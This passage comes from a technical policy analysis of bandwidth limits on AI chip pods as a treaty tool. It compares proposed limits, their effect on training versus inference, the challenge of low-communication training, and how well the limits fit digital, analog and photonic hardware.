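| Low-communication training needs | 13.1 MB/s | 131 MB/s |
| Inference needs | 85 KB/s | 850 KB/s |
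| Low-communication training compared with inference | 154 times | 154 times |
| Training under a 1 Mb/s limit | about 100 times slower | about 1,000 times slower |
| Inference under a 1 Mb/s limit | full speed | 15% of full speed |

Training still needs 154 times as much bandwidth as inference, because both demands rise with the pod's speed. But both now exceed the limit of 1 Mb/s, which would stop the training and also most of the inference it was meant to allow. Raising the limit to 10 Mb/s would fix this for the faster pod. But on a pod of H100s, 10 Mb/s would slow training only about tenfold, so a treaty covering both kinds of hardware could not use a single limit.

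The gap would shrink if new hardware sped up inference more than training. This is plausible, since the larger photonic processors and analog chips described earlier have only run models that were already trained. If a pod became ten times faster at inference but no faster at training, the ratio would fall from 154 to about 15. Any limit that left inference at full speed could then slow training by a factor of at most about 15.

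No limit on outside traffic can stop one pod from training a model alone, and faster chips shorten the time this takes. At the speed of Meta's run, 128 H100s would need over 23 years to do all the computing for Llama 3.1 405B. A pod ten times faster would need a little over two years. For DeepSeek-V3, which took a tenth as much computing, the faster pod would need about three months. A rule therefore has to limit a pod's computing speed as well as its links. For analog and photonic chips, that requires deciding how to count operations, which is also a problem for the export rules.

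### Prototypes and proposals from 2026

The 2024 calculation is already out of date for digital chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 current GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, needs about 1.4 MB/s for inference. That is 11 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested. Training the same model with an exchange at every step would need on the order of 100 GB/s.

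Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on hardware, using two servers with two GPUs each. A program on each server counted the bytes sent and received and would raise an alarm if the average rate rose above a threshold. Ordinary training of two small language models produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic between the servers. Text inference stayed far below 1 MB/s, and generating images at one request every two seconds peaked at about 700 KB/s. Generating videos used less bandwidth because each one took longer to compute. Training with DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges, cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. At their proposed hard limit of 1 MB/s, sending that 100 GB would take at least half a day.

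They conclude that the mechanism is promising but say that the prototype lacks realism. Its thresholds don't carry over directly to large systems. The hard limit of 1 MB/s is lower than their estimate of 1.4 MB/s for 72 GPUs, and they expect developers and inspectors to negotiate a higher limit where inference needs it.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, proposes a limit of 1 Gb/s, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's. Its pod is a rack of 72 GPUs that sustains 5.6 times the speed of 128 H100s in the Llama run. The brief's estimate for inference also includes large numbers of images, which could need 30 to 60 MB/s, and still leaves spare bandwidth under the limit.

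The table shows how long a pod would take to send the 8.1 GB compressed Llama update under each limit. For comparison, 128 H100s take 620 seconds to compute the 100 steps between updates.

| Proposal | Limit on outside traffic | Time to send 8.1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Early Bureau of Industry and Security idea | 1 GB/s | 8 seconds |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gb/s | about 1 minute |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, hard limit | 1 MB/s | over 2 hours |
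| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mb/s | 18 hours |

The two higher limits would barely slow this kind of training, so Lucid Computing adds two other restrictions. A pod would have just enough memory to run a current leading model, while training a model ten times as large would need 36 to 71 times the pod's memory. A router would also send each user request to a random pod, so a pod could not easily pass data to a particular partner. The brief estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many GPUs or as much time. That figure comes from an analysis generated by an AI model, and the company has not built or tested the system. The brief acknowledges that the design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest.

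### Low-communication training

The most common objection is that developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" for this reason. They would use fixed sets only alongside methods that track total computing. O'Gara and colleagues also expect low-communication training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens chip licensing or location checks.

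Scher and Thiergart reply that their calculation already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. They think further improvements are unlikely to bring training traffic down to the level of inference, although regulators might have to lower the limit over time. The published tests used far more bandwidth than the 1 Mb/s limit allows. Google DeepMind's run across four regions used at least 2 Gb/s, 2,000 times the limit. But the Bureau's early figure of 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) would not have restricted that run.

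They also considered pipeline parallelism between pods. With each token represented by 5,000 two-byte numbers, a 1 Mb/s link could carry only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) supports the claim that slow links greatly delay conventional training. It estimates that training a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 linked satellites would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than in a data centre on the ground, because the links between satellites are so slow. The estimate doesn't cover developers who reorganise training to communicate less.

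### The burden on permitted work

At a limit of 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest occasionally opening the fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, loading the model would take about 16 seconds. They leave the details to future work, but inspectors would have to make sure nothing else passed through while the connection was open.

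Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured 700 KB/s for image generation, more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, with closer oversight for the rest.

Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod could only receive requests and return answers, so the model's web searches and any programs it runs would have to run on other machines. The company considers this restriction manageable for ordinary text generation but disruptive for fine-tuning, debugging and research.

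A bandwidth cap could also harm other users of the same hardware. O'Gara and colleagues ask how a limit in the networking equipment could avoid disrupting work unrelated to AI training. Ansari writes that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which thresholds would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. Such an analysis would have to cover many kinds of work separately. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues studied training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs. They found that some workloads hardly respond to extra bandwidth, while others slow down sharply below a certain bandwidth, which varies substantially between workloads.

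### Dependence on today's way of building models

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits depend on how developers currently build models and may "lose efficacy" if that changes. They give the example of a future in which most of the computing for training goes into generating text for a model to learn from. Generating text is inference, which the limits permit. If it took up 90% of the computing, slowing the remaining 10% a hundredfold would make the whole run take only about 11 times as long.

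A government that withdrew from the agreement could also switch its pods back to full speed. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage, because a treaty that is easier to leave may be easier to sign. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes for checking that chips only run inference would probably be ineffective. Scher and Thiergart say that the physical security around each pod must prevent hidden means of communication, and they expect engineers to be able to solve this.

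### The fit with each kind of hardware

| Design | What an inspector checks | Digital chips | Analog or photonic cores with a digital boundary | Analog links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Which chips can connect, and the speed of outside links | Applies if chips can verify each other | Applies if manufacturers add the same security circuits | Hard to apply, because an identity check doesn't cover the signal |
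| Adjustable cap | How many chips each chip may reach | Applies if chips can verify each other | Applies if manufacturers add the same security circuits | Hard to apply, for the same reason |
| Encrypted interconnect | Which chips hold keys | Needs encryption circuits on every fast link | Needs the same circuits, possibly at higher speed | Fails if the receiver computes with the signal directly |
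| Slow networking equipment | The speed and switch position at the pod's edge | Applies | Applies | Applies if the rule bans analog cables at the pod's edge |

If devices send and receive digital data, a switch or counter at the edge of the pod works the same way whether they compute digitally, in analog or with light. Identity checks need only small digital circuits, which analog and photonic processors could include alongside their existing control and memory circuits. Encryption has to run as fast as the links. A device ten times as fast as an H100 would need to encrypt 434 GB/s of tensor traffic in the Llama layout if its partners were separate devices.

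Pod size is harder to set. If each analog chip had the capacity of the prototype that Nandakumar and colleagues used, a pod of 128 would hold 192 million weights, about 6% of one Llama layer. Activations would then have to pass between pods, and a 1 Mb/s limit would make inference impossible. At a billion weights per chip, the whole model would need about 400 chips. A rule based on chip count would therefore need a different number for each type of chip.

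Analog in-memory training could undermine a limit on bandwidth between pods more seriously. On GPUs, inference needs one copy of the model, while a large training run needs many copies that exchange gradients, and the limit restricts that exchange between pods. The analog pipeline that Wu, Xiao and colleagues proposed trains a single copy and never exchanges gradients. The limit would stop this pipeline if it were split between pods, since each boundary in the Llama example would have to carry about 500,000 times as much traffic as the limit allows. But a pod large enough to run the model could also hold the whole pipeline, and training would then send almost nothing outside the pod. This is hypothetical for now, because researchers have tested the method only in simulation on small networks. If such hardware existed, a regulator would have to control what happened inside the pod.

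Analog links would cause less trouble for the networking-equipment design than for the others. An inspector could not easily tell how many bits an analog link carries, but a rule could avoid the problem by allowing only approved digital equipment at the pod's edge and banning every other cable there. This would not make text inference harder, because text is already digital. The rule would not need to cover analog links inside the pod. It would, however, hinder a system like Netcast, which only runs a trained model but needs far more traffic than the limit allows.

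Designs that check individual chips have no such simple solution. Two chips joined by an analog link could prove their identities over a separate digital connection, but that would not prove the analog signal came from the approved chip.

A competing group of proposals would record traffic instead of slowing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes network taps, which capture the data on a link, and a separate secure facility that re-runs a random sample of the recorded work to check it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, but finds that tapping the traffic inside would be much harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also focuses on the connection between the data centre and the outside.

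Taps can provide stronger evidence than a bandwidth cap because they show what the chips computed. But Lucid Computing notes that even GPUs don't always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, which makes it difficult to check work by re-running it. An analog core adds noise to every multiplication, so a checker would have to accept larger differences between the original and the repeat, and could miss small deviations from the declared work. A bandwidth cap avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the results of the computation.
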